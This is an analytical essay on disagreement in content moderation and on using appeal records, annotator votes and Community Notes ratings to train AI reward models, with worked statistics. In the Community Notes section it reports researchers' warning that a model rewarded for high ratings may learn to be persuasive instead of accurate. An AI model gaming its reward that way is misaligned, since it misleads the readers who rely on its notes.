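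The survey also described the harm the posts had caused, which a moderator seldom knows. It therefore measured how people weigh free speech against harm once the facts are settled. In the Armenian meme case, that corresponds to a board member's threshold for restoring the post, not to the member's reading of the image. People could disagree about Inês's cartoon because they have different thresholds or because they read it differently. The results are also limited to the United States, where support for free expression is unusually strong.

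A later conjoint survey suggests that the party gap depends on the subject. *Illusory interparty disagreement* reports a December 2023 survey of 3,357 Americans about posts attacking racial or ethnic groups. The posts varied in their target, the severity of the attack, and the poster's party and position in society. Participants said what they would do about the posts, then guessed what typical supporters of each party would do. Partisans largely agreed on which hate speech to remove, but did not know it. Claims about what others find acceptable, such as an appellant's claim that "nobody minds this sort of joke", are therefore poor evidence.

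### Rating real comments

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. But people can call a comment toxic without wanting it removed. Inês, for example, would probably call the sign in her cartoon toxic, and she drew it for that reason.

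Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked a question closer to moderation. They recruited 1,000 people from two crowdwork sites and showed each of them 20 pairs of nearly identical comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed how the average American would answer.

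The table shows each group's odds of accepting unequal treatment, relative to the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
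| White | Non-white | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |

The abstract reports significant gaps in fairness preferences by race and LGBTQ+ identity, but those gaps appear only in people's guesses about the average American. For their own opinions, only age, politics and education had significant effects. (The text also describes the age effect on personal opinions in the opposite direction from the odds in the table.)

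Even the statistically significant effects are modest. If 40% of younger people accepted unequal treatment of a pair, an odds ratio of 0.85 would mean that about 36% of older people did. Most of the disagreement would be between people of the same age. A developer who balanced a panel by age, politics and education would improve its coverage, but could not treat any member's views as representative of a group.

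Lerner and colleagues deliberately chose 1,500 pairs that had divided earlier annotators, so their results don't show how common disagreement is. The choice did provide a useful check, though. They measured variability as

$$u = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose answer $i$. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random will differ. The median was 0.198 in the older data, and 0.558 when new participants judged the selected pairs. Pairs that divided one set of raters therefore tended to divide another, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find contested items by looking for past disputes. The result doesn't rule out confusion, however, because a badly worded pair can also produce mixed answers every time.

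### Who would complain, and who did

The results from Kumar and colleagues hint at who might end up in Daniel's position. If people who have been harassed see more comments as toxic, they may also report more of them and complain more often when a platform leaves them up. But they may equally have learned that complaining achieves nothing. Rating a comment in a survey takes little effort and carries no risk of retaliation, so the ratings can't show which is more common.

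Surveys that ask people whether they appealed may overstate the appeal rate, because people may remember a removal better if they contested it. Suppose 1,000 people lose a post and 50 appeal. A year later, all 50 remember the removal, but only 380 of the other 950 do. A survey of people who remember losing a post would put the appeal rate at 50 out of 430, or about 12%, instead of 5%. Researchers could avoid this by drawing names from the platform's log and contacting people soon after the removal. They could then ask those who didn't appeal whether they had missed the notice, agreed with the decision, expected to lose or thought the post wasn't worth the trouble. If most stayed silent because they agreed with the removal, the missing appeals hide little disagreement, but they could hide a great deal if most expected to lose.

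Claims that a platform removes one group's posts more often need similar care. Suppose migrants lose twice as many posts as other users. They might post more about subjects that trigger the classifier, other users might report them more, or moderators might treat their posts differently from identical posts by others. Only the last is unequal treatment by moderators, though a classifier that can't tell abuse from people discussing it would also be unfair. To test whether moderators treat groups differently, researchers could adapt the paired comments that Lerner and colleagues used, giving moderators the same post with different details about its author and comparing their decisions.

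### Asking the same person twice

A single round of ratings can't show whether people who disagreed would give the same answers again. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define *noise* as unwanted variation that hides the true label, such as variation caused by inattention or unclear instructions. They treat disagreement as *signal* when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences to answer. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and raters who resemble the system's users.

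They also warn against using rigid definitions to force agreement. In one study of television violence, detailed rules produced consistent labels but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Moderators trained on a long rulebook could likewise agree with one another but not with people who weren't trained on it.

These precautions reduce noise but don't measure what remains. In their own case study, Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.21 out of 1. They had excluded six people who failed an attention check, but nobody answered the same question twice, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the disagreement was stable.

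Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a statistical model that separates the possibilities. Person $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$, and the label is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is error caused by the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the person's consistent tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing lapse, such as one caused by fatigue. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues extend the model so that the true label can differ from person to person. They tested their approach on the task of judging how one sentence relates to another, so it still needs testing on moderation.

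Tracking a person's verdicts across many posts can reveal that she is generally strict, but she has to judge a particular cartoon again before researchers can tell whether her first verdict on it was a considered view or a slip.

With yes-or-no answers, the calculation is simple. Let $D_b$ be the chance that two different people give different answers about a post, and $D_w$ the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. If the occasions are independent, the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people is

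$$1 - \frac{D_w}{D_b}$$

Suppose a panel splits 60–40 over Inês's cartoon. Two people then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If 12% of people change their own answer when asked again, 75% of the disagreement is stable. If 40% change it, as in the careless crowd that rated the two jokes, only 17% is stable. Even that 17% arises because some people consistently choose the same joke while the others click at random, not because there are two opposing camps.

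Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, notes that researchers measure people's agreement with themselves far more rarely than their agreement with one another. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argued that checks of self-agreement are especially valuable for subjective tasks, where a careful person may disagree with others but should still be consistent. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier hate speech dataset had used them.

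The available repeat studies are small, and none concerns moderation decisions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. With so few repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to just over 80%.

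The interval between ratings also matters, because people may remember their earlier answers after a few minutes and may have changed their minds after a few months. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated images again after six months, and the two sets of scores agreed only moderately (0.54, with partial credit for near misses). The researchers think the annotator had become more critical with experience, a change that would be counted as carelessness under the formula above.

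In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with each annotator's own earlier scores, so much of their original disagreement was temporary. Their scores changed most on the texts where they had first differed most, although this would also happen if the largest differences were partly due to chance.

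*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds no small group of careless annotators whom a developer could remove to eliminate most of the inconsistency in a dataset of judgments about harm. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied gradually from person to person. The analysis compared each person's answers within a theme, so someone who drew a fine distinction between two similar cases could look inconsistent. Repeating identical cases would avoid that problem.

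### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Surveys can measure disagreement, but they don't test whether people appeal the right cases. The closest test comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a separate court. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) covers nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. During that period, the Board randomly sent 5–10% of its draft decisions to a team of staff lawyers, who looked for legal errors and wrote to the judge when they found one.

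Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike at the start. Any later difference in how often veterans appealed, or how often the court sent cases back, would show the effect of the review. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on either.

The Board used the same program to report that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). But Ho and Marcus explain in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had judged free of error, the court still reversed or sent back about three-quarters of them.

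More recent figures show a similar contrast. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 randomly selected drafts (8.1%) in fiscal year 2022. Between 2019 and 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

A large part of the gap between those figures must come from different standards. Selection alone could in principle reconcile them, since if veterans appealed only the worst tenth of decisions, an 80% failure rate among those would amount to about 8% of all decisions. But selection can't explain the earlier finding about decisions that reviewers had cleared, because hardly any of those should have come back if reviewers and the court had competently applied the same standard.

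According to GAO, the reviewers count only errors that the Board considers "undebatable", and most of the team must agree that an error exists, whereas the court can return a case because the Board explained its decision badly. Bad explanations make up about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for returning cases. Many cases are returned by agreement between the parties, without a judge examining them, so a returned case doesn't show that the veteran should have won.

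Platforms that audit random samples of their own removals face the same choice of standard. An audit that counts only undebatable errors will leave out contested posts, however many it samples. The Board also had a reason to prefer a forgiving standard, because it presented the accuracy rate to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude that aiming for a high accuracy rate conflicted with correcting errors. A platform that advertises its precision has a similar incentive, so its audit should not be the only check on its appeals.

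The comparison with platforms has limits. Veterans' cases can involve thousands of pages of evidence and years of waiting, while a user can contest a deleted post in a minute. Lawyers judged whether the Board had followed the law, and nobody asked the public whether the law was fair. The most important limit for the problem of missing verdicts is that the court reviewed only decisions that veterans appealed. The random review also covered unappealed decisions, but under the more forgiving standard, so the study can't show how the court would have ruled on them.

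### The missing experiment

A decisive study would have the same people judge appealed and unappealed decisions by the same standard. None of the studies above does this. Kozyreva and colleagues used invented posts, Lerner and colleagues used comments with no appeal history, and the veterans' study relied on lawyers and a court.

A platform could run the experiment by drawing 500 posts at random from each of four groups:

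- removals that nobody appealed
- removals that users appealed and reviewers upheld
- removals that reviewers reversed
- posts left up after someone reported them

The researchers would need to know how large each group is to weight the results back to the full set of decisions. They would also need to separate the reported posts by whether the person who reported them appealed.

The panel should be a random sample of adults who understand the language and local context. Its members should see the post, the surrounding conversation and the rule in force at the time, but not the platform's decision or whether anyone appealed. Only users who appealed, such as Inês, wrote explanations, so showing these to the panel would reveal which posts had been appealed and give those users an advantage. The researchers could ask every sampled user for an explanation, but some would not reply. It would be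 safer to withhold all explanations at first, then show the available ones to a separate panel and measure how much the two panels' answers differ.

Each panel member would say what the post means, whether it breaks the rule, and whether the platform should allow it regardless of the rule. Their answers would show whether people disagree about what Inês meant, what a vague exception covers, or whether the rule is right.

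A panel of five per post would be too small. If everyone agrees about a post but each person has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer by accident, five people would still split 3–2 about 8% of the time. If only 2% of removals were contested, false alarms would easily outnumber real cases. With 30 people, at least ten would dissent by accident on only about one such post in 2,000. A rule that requires at least ten on each side would still catch about 82% of posts on which the public is divided 60–40.

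Collecting 30 judgments on each of 2,000 posts would produce 60,000 judgments, and repeating a fifth of them several weeks later would add 12,000. If each person made 40 judgments, the study would need 1,800 people. This is fewer than Kozyreva and colleagues recruited, although each person would have more work to do. The greater obstacle is that only the platform has both the posts and the appeal records.

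The results could change how a developer uses appeals. In the example of the platform that removed 1,000,000 posts, 20,000 of which users appealed, the panel is divided over 2,200 of the appealed posts, or 11%. If it is also divided over 2% of the unappealed removals, those contain another 19,600 contested posts. Searching the appeals would then turn up contested posts five and a half times as often as searching unappealed removals at random, but the appeals would contain only about 10% of all the contested posts. If the panel is instead divided over 11% of both groups, searching the appeals is no better than searching removals at random.

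The researchers should also check whether the contested posts among appealed and unappealed removals concern the same subjects and divide the same people. Appeals might contain more disputes about political jokes, for example, while unappealed removals contain more disputes about how migrants describe their own experiences. In that case, collecting more appeals would give a developer a larger dataset that still underrepresents the disputes about migrants' accounts.

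## Turning dispute records into training data

No developer appears to have published a preference model trained on users' appeals against content moderation. The closest public system helps Amazon decide sellers' appeals by looking up old cases, without changing the underlying model. Most evidence on how dispute records might help with training therefore comes from related work on annotators, volunteer moderators and Community Notes.

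The possible uses make very different demands on the records. The table runs from the least ambitious to the most:

| Use | What it requires | Records that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hard test cases | The item, and signs that informed people split over it | Oversight Board decisions with a dissent, Wikipedia discussions without consensus, public Reddit logs |
| Predicting which items people will contest | Several judgments per item, or a way to follow each judge across items | Public Reddit logs, Community Notes |
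| Soft labels | The share of people who chose each answer | Community Notes, and Wykop's votes if it released them |
| Modelling groups separately | The judges' identities, traits or communities | Community Notes, subreddits, Taobao juries |
| Written precedents | The item, the decision and the reasons | Oversight Board, User Rights, Wikipedia |
| Rewarding outputs that bridge divides | Many ratings per item from people with a known rating history | Community Notes |

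Platforms' appeal logs are missing from the last column because outsiders can't see the disputed posts. A platform could use its logs internally for test cases and precedents, but the logs rarely contain enough judgments of any one post for the other uses.

### Hard cases for testing

Dispute records are easiest to use as test sets, because a test set doesn't have to be representative. It only needs posts on which informed people disagree, such as the Armenian meme. Somebody has to read every case to exclude filter mistakes, such as the removal of a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren".

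The developer also has to decide what counts as a good answer. If the Oversight Board's majority view is the only correct one, a model that explains both readings of the meme loses marks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a similar flaw in WildBench, a benchmark in which one language model grades the answers of others. They read the 50 prompts that their own model predicted to be most divisive. In 21, the disagreement was over whether to comply with the request or refuse it, and the grader preferred the complying answer every time. Zhang and colleagues would remove such prompts from general tests of ability. Researchers studying contested content would do better to keep them in a separate test that scores whether a model recognises the disagreement.

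### Predicting which cases will divide people

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that predicts how each member of a Reddit moderation team would rule on a comment. When the tool predicts that they would disagree, it recommends that several moderators vote.

A model can predict disagreement directly from the text, which requires several labels per item but not the labelers' identities. It can instead learn each labeler's habits and predict their votes one at a time, which requires identities but works even if each item has only one label. Public Reddit logs suit the second method because they show which moderator took each action.

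In simulations on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, where crowdworkers applied a real rule from the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, similar consistency required sending 60%. With panels of three, 1,000 comments would need 3,000 votes if every comment went to a panel, about 1,670 if a third did, and 2,200 if 60% did. The saving in votes is modest on the more realistic task. Some of the crowdworkers' disagreement may come from not knowing the rule well, which would not be a problem for experienced moderators.

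An AI developer could use a similar predictor to decide which items need more annotators. But a predictor trained on the votes of a subreddit's moderators can't identify posts that migrants and other readers disagree about if none of the moderators are migrants.

### Keeping the split in the label

Many annotation projects reduce several votes to one winning label. A *soft label* preserves the split in votes. If 60 of 100 people would leave Inês's cartoon up, the training target is 0.6 instead of "leave up". Whether soft labels help depends on why people disagree.

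Zhang and colleagues examined individual judgments in two datasets of paired AI answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators diverged over which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause. One disagreement could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
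| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Which refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the AI is able to do | 4% | 4% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask annotators to judge the same pair twice. So an annotator who chose at random between a long answer and a short one would look like someone with a preference about length.

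Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict scores on a five-point scale, using averaged or majority labels. The model's scores for a pair of answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on which was better, and by 1.34 when they had strong, opposite preferences. A system trained on those scores would learn to favour one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it favours an answer that everyone prefers. Training the reward model on every individual label did not fix this.

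Their remedy is a *distributional* reward model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. Two jokes might both average 3 out of 5, one because everyone finds it passable and the other because half the audience loves it and half hates it. Only the second should get a high variance. The researchers tested whether models could tell such cases apart by measuring the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair people agreed on. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The mean-and-variance model did better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer as often as before. Even at 0.62, it misranks more than a third of such comparisons.

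Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a cheaper fix that keeps the usual single score. They added a *margin* to the training objective, meaning an amount by which the winning answer's score should exceed the loser's. If $k$ of $n$ judges prefer the first answer, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

and the model minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}} - m)$$

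where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. Ten votes to none gives a margin of 1, six to four gives 0.2, and an even split gives 0. The model therefore learns larger gaps where people agree.

Collecting ten human votes per pair was too expensive, so a language model supplied the votes instead. On 150 test pairs, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for requests with several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 for those with one. The human estimates came from three annotators who guessed how ten people would vote. Surveys of Democrats and Republicans on hate speech show how wrong such guesses can be. Actual votes from a record such as Wykop's would be better than both the model's votes and the annotators' guesses. The method also names a winner for every pair, even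 when the votes split five to five.

A more recent experiment skips the reward model and trains language models directly on the ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and handled disagreement in five ways:

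| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity of the models' answers |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgment | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement carries meaningful signal. Some of the gap between training on every rating and training only on unanimous responses must come from the amount of data. The first method used 5,475 ratings, while raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the 1,761 responses. Comparing the average rating with one rater's judgment is fairer because both give one label per response, and the average did much better. But averaging three ratings would help even if all the disagreement were carelessness, because random errors partly cancel out. The experiment supports keeping every rating without showing why people disagreed. It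 also measured the toxicity of the answers, as graded by another language model, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily reflect the views of a divided public.

### What selection costs a model

An ordinary appeal yields only one new verdict, but a model can learn how opinion divides from many such verdicts on similar posts. What it learns is distorted because users choose whether to appeal. Suppose a network removes 1,000 cartoons that look alike to a model, and 100 would go back up if a randomly chosen person judged each one. The users who posted those 100 have good explanations, which the log doesn't record, and 30% of them appeal. Only 5% of the users who posted the other 900 appeal. Even if reviewers judge exactly as the public would, they see 30 + 45 = 75 appeals and restore 30 of them, or 40%, although the public would restore only 10% of all the removed cartoons.

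The model should learn that the log-odds of restoring such a cartoon are

$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx -2.20$$

Trained on the appeals alone, it learns

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx -0.41$$

The error of 1.79 is the natural logarithm of 6, because the cartoons that people would restore were six times as likely as the others to reach a reviewer. If that ratio were the same for every kind of post, every score would be 1.79 too high, but the gaps between scores, which a preference model uses to rank items, would still be right.

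The ratio probably varies. Suppose it is 6 for political jokes and 1 for migrants' accounts of their own experiences, and that people would restore 10% of each. The model would score the jokes 1.79 higher, as if 86% of people found a joke more acceptable than a migrant's account. That gap would come entirely from differences in who appeals, not from what people accept.

The standard correction weights each appeal by one divided by its probability of occurring. In the example, the 30 restored cartoons count as 30/0.30 = 100 and the 45 upheld removals as 45/0.05 = 900, which recovers the true 10%. But this requires knowing which cartoons had a 30% chance of appeal. An analyst who sees only the log finds 75 appeals among 1,000 similar removals and gives each the same weight of 13.3, so the estimate stays at 40%.

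Reweighting cannot restore cases that never appear in the data, and it becomes unstable when appeals are rare. If a certain kind of post has a 0.1% chance of appeal, each appeal counts as 1,000 posts, so one reviewer's mistake can change what the model learns about all of them.

Researchers have begun to build such corrections into reward models. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies clicks and copies in conversations with an AI system. A user who copies an answer presumably likes it, but one who doesn't may dislike it or may have no use for a copy. The method therefore estimates, for each answer, the chance that the user likes it and the chance that a user who likes it would click or copy. It then divides the uncopied answers proportionally between users who disliked them and users who liked them but had no use for a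 copy.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if those group probabilities are correct, but that condition is hard to meet. If users copy 20% of some kind of answer, they may like 80% of those answers and copy a quarter of the ones they like, or they may like 40% and copy half. Both explanations fit the copying data equally well, so choosing between them requires other information. Wang and colleagues tested the method on existing preference datasets in which they simulated users' willingness to act, so the tests don't show how well it would work with real users, whose habits are unknown.

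Appeals have one advantage over clicks because an upheld appeal is a definite "no" from the reviewer. The unappealed cases remain a problem, and a small random sample would help more than a cleverer formula. If reviewers judged 500 randomly chosen removed cartoons and restored 50, the 95% range for the log-odds of restoration would be about −2.5 to −1.9. A million self-selected appeals with the same bias would give a precise but wrong estimate of −0.41.

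### Whose verdict the model predicts

When groups disagree, a developer can predict their verdicts separately and postpone the choice between them. Gordon and colleagues proposed *jury learning* for this purpose in 2022. As Koshy and colleagues describe it, the model learns to predict each annotator's label, and the person who deploys it decides which annotators' voices to amplify. Pooling labels involves the same kind of choice but hides it. With jury learning, a moderator could ask how a jury of twelve would judge Inês's cartoon if six jurors resembled Daniel, then see whether the verdict changes with only two.

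Jury learning requires a record of which annotator gave which label. Koshy and colleagues report that demographic details added little accuracy in a toxicity task, so a developer may not need to collect data on sensitive personal traits. This finding fits the survey evidence that people of the same age or party often disagree with one another.

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035, which is less than half the 0.084 difference between using all ratings and using the majority vote. Agreement within the groups was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a model trained on women's ratings still averages over much disagreement among women.

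Communities offer another way to divide people, and Reddit records which community each comment belongs to. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and tested whether language models could recognise the comments that each community valued. Models given only a plain prompt missed more than 80% of them. Showing the models the surrounding conversation reduced the problem but didn't solve it, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on each community's own data. If so, a developer can't replace the records by asking a general model what a given subreddit would like. However, the result concerns what communities value, and a comment that nobody values may still be acceptable.

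### Precedents instead of new weights

Written decisions let a developer give the model past cases to consult instead of retraining it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built such a system for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. A language model first turns a new post into a structured summary that keeps the risky phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of up to 40,000. Among those, it considers only the cases that are similar enough and gives the post their most common label. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

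Precedents have helped in other tests too. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that a model chose the applicable policy more accurately on two moderation benchmarks when it was given similar past cases.

Xiaohongshu's system produces the same output from a vote of nine precedents to seven as from a vote of sixteen to none. The system could report the split, but the split would show how mixed the similar cases were, not how many people disagreed about any one of them. The library also stores a reason for each decision, but the reasons don't affect the vote.

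For contested posts, a language model that reads the reasons for decisions would probably be more useful than one that counts labels. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) suggest in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that AI systems follow the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissent. A library entry for the Armenian meme could contain the majority's argument that the format exposes contradictions and the minority's doubts about the user's intent. A model that retrieved this entry when judging Inês's cartoon would have to assess how clearly she signalled her mockery. The Oversight Board and User Rights publish enough reasoning to start such a library, though the Board's cases are few and come from one company's platforms.

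### Learning from Amazon's corrected appeals

The system at Amazon also relies on precedents. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a process in which a first reviewer rejects a seller's appeal and a second reviewer may overturn the rejection. The system extracts the evidence and each reviewer's checks and conclusions from old cases. For a new appeal, it finds similar cases, lists the checks that resolved them and looks for the evidence those checks need. If the evidence is missing, it requests more information.

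The test set had only 27 cases, and the second reviewer had overturned 19 of them. A program that approved every appeal would therefore have been right 70.4% of the time. A language model that wasn't given old cases scored 70.8%, and the full system scored 95.8%.

No whole number of correct answers out of 27 gives the reported 70.8% or 95.8%, but 17 and 23 out of 24 do. The model that received old cases as plain text scored 63.0%, which is 17 out of 27. Du and colleagues conclude that unstructured precedents made the model worse, but the model may have got 17 cases right both with and without them, out of different totals. For the full system, 23 out of 24 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79% to almost 100%.

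The live results are stronger. In the first 136 appeals after the launch in January 2026, the system matched the second reviewer in 132, or 97.1%. (The abstract gives 96.3%, which would be 131 matches.) The system never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer had kept blocked.

This is good evidence that a company can learn from its own corrections, but it has little to do with contested preferences. Second reviewers performed an average of 4.9 checks in the cases they overturned and 2.0 in the others. In one case, deciding who was responsible for an expired food product depended on stock records, a warehouse inspection and a call to the supplier. Reviewers who had seen that evidence would mostly agree, but no similar check could settle the dispute over Inês's cartoon.

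### Community ratings as a reward

The most ambitious proposal would train a model to produce text that people on different sides approve of. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, call this *reinforcement learning from community feedback* in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft note. The system would combine those predictions into the note's expected intercept, the part of the Community Notes score that reflects approval across viewpoints, and use it as the reward for the AI writer.

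Li and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for high ratings may learn to be persuasive instead of accurate, and may settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding novelty, so that the model keeps trying new approaches. Blandness is an especially serious danger for contested content, because the reward would teach a model to avoid disagreement, which is useful for fact-checking notes but much less so for jokes. Satire that works often annoys its target's supporters, so a system rewarded for bridging would have a reason never to draw Inês's cartoon.

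No trial of the full method appears to be public. The closest evidence comes from an AI writer that its developers prompted but did not train on ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, as described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. One language model searched for evidence, and another decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. Li and Bakker used about 108,000 ratings to compare the writer's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

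On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by about the same amount, but the coefficients for right-leaning raters imply an advantage of only about 0.01, so the bridging is weaker than the average suggests. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time.

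X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. AI writers could only write notes on posts that enough users had already flagged, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the scoring algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. A model trained with X's published scores as its reward would be rewarded partly for how early its notes appeared.

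The AI writer's worst fault, adding unnecessary notes, matters more here. Among raters who found fault with a note, 36.6% marked AI notes as unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for human notes. This often happened when the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. For example, it might respond to Inês's cartoon with a note saying that the town never put up the sign.

Training on ratings might fix this, since an unnecessary note would get a low reward. But the ratings cover only the notes the writer submitted. The writer skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because people seemed unlikely to find them misleading, and nobody rated those decisions. It could therefore learn which notes to withhold, but not which skipped posts needed one. To collect the missing ratings, its developers would have to submit notes on a random sample of the posts it would otherwise skip.

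Humans also write a shrinking share of the record. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight AI bots write half of X's notes. If several of these bots are trained on the same ratings, raters will increasingly choose between notes already optimized for their approval.

### Company policy or human preference?

A sceptic could object that training on these records teaches a model what a company allows, regardless of what people prefer. In Lu and colleagues' dataset, 10,000 of the 50,000 posts received a different label after Xiaohongshu changed its policy on posts that set men and women against each other. A model that had learned the old labels perfectly would have been wrong about a fifth of the posts under the new policy, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

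Appeals don't escape the problem because, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the second reviewer shares the policy, training and tools behind the first decision.

One reply is to give the model the rule along with the post. The model then learns how people apply a given rule, and the developer can replace the text when the rule changes. This works fairly well for disagreements over a vague exception. It doesn't help if Inês thinks the rule itself is wrong, because the reviewer had no power to agree with her. Her written explanation is better evidence of that disagreement than the verdict, so a developer should store the two in separate fields and not train on the verdict as if it resolved her objection.

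The objection is weaker for records in which users judge the disputes. Taobao's jurors and X's raters work within a company's system, but they vote as they like. The objection still applies to ordinary appeal outcomes. A developer who trains on those can avoid the misattribution that Coyne describes only by calling the result a model of one company's enforcement.

### From posts to an assistant's answers

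Even a perfect record of what people accept in posts might not show what they want from an AI assistant. Some people who would defend Inês's right to post her cartoon would object to an assistant drawing it, because a network that leaves the cartoon up is tolerating her speech, while an assistant that draws it is speaking itself, or at least helping. An assistant also has more options than a moderator, who mostly chooses between leaving a post up and taking it down. The assistant can ask what the user means, soften the wording or draw a different joke.

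The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that moderation records would miss a lot. Length was the most common cause in both datasets, and moderation appeals don't concern the length of posts. Disputes over whether to comply or refuse, the closest equivalent to leaving a post up or removing it, accounted for 5% of cases in one dataset and 4% in the other. Safety and the wording of refusals mattered more in MultiPref but did not appear in the HelpSteer2 sample. Moderation disputes could therefore inform a narrow but important part of an assistant's behaviour, but not its general style.

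Some evidence suggests that models can learn from what communities accept. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) represent each accepted reply as a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. For a new question, they favor candidate answers that fall where accepted replies to similar questions are dense. They applied this method to communities that included eating disorder support groups and Russian-language forums documenting conflict. Human annotators, experts and AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the comparison methods.

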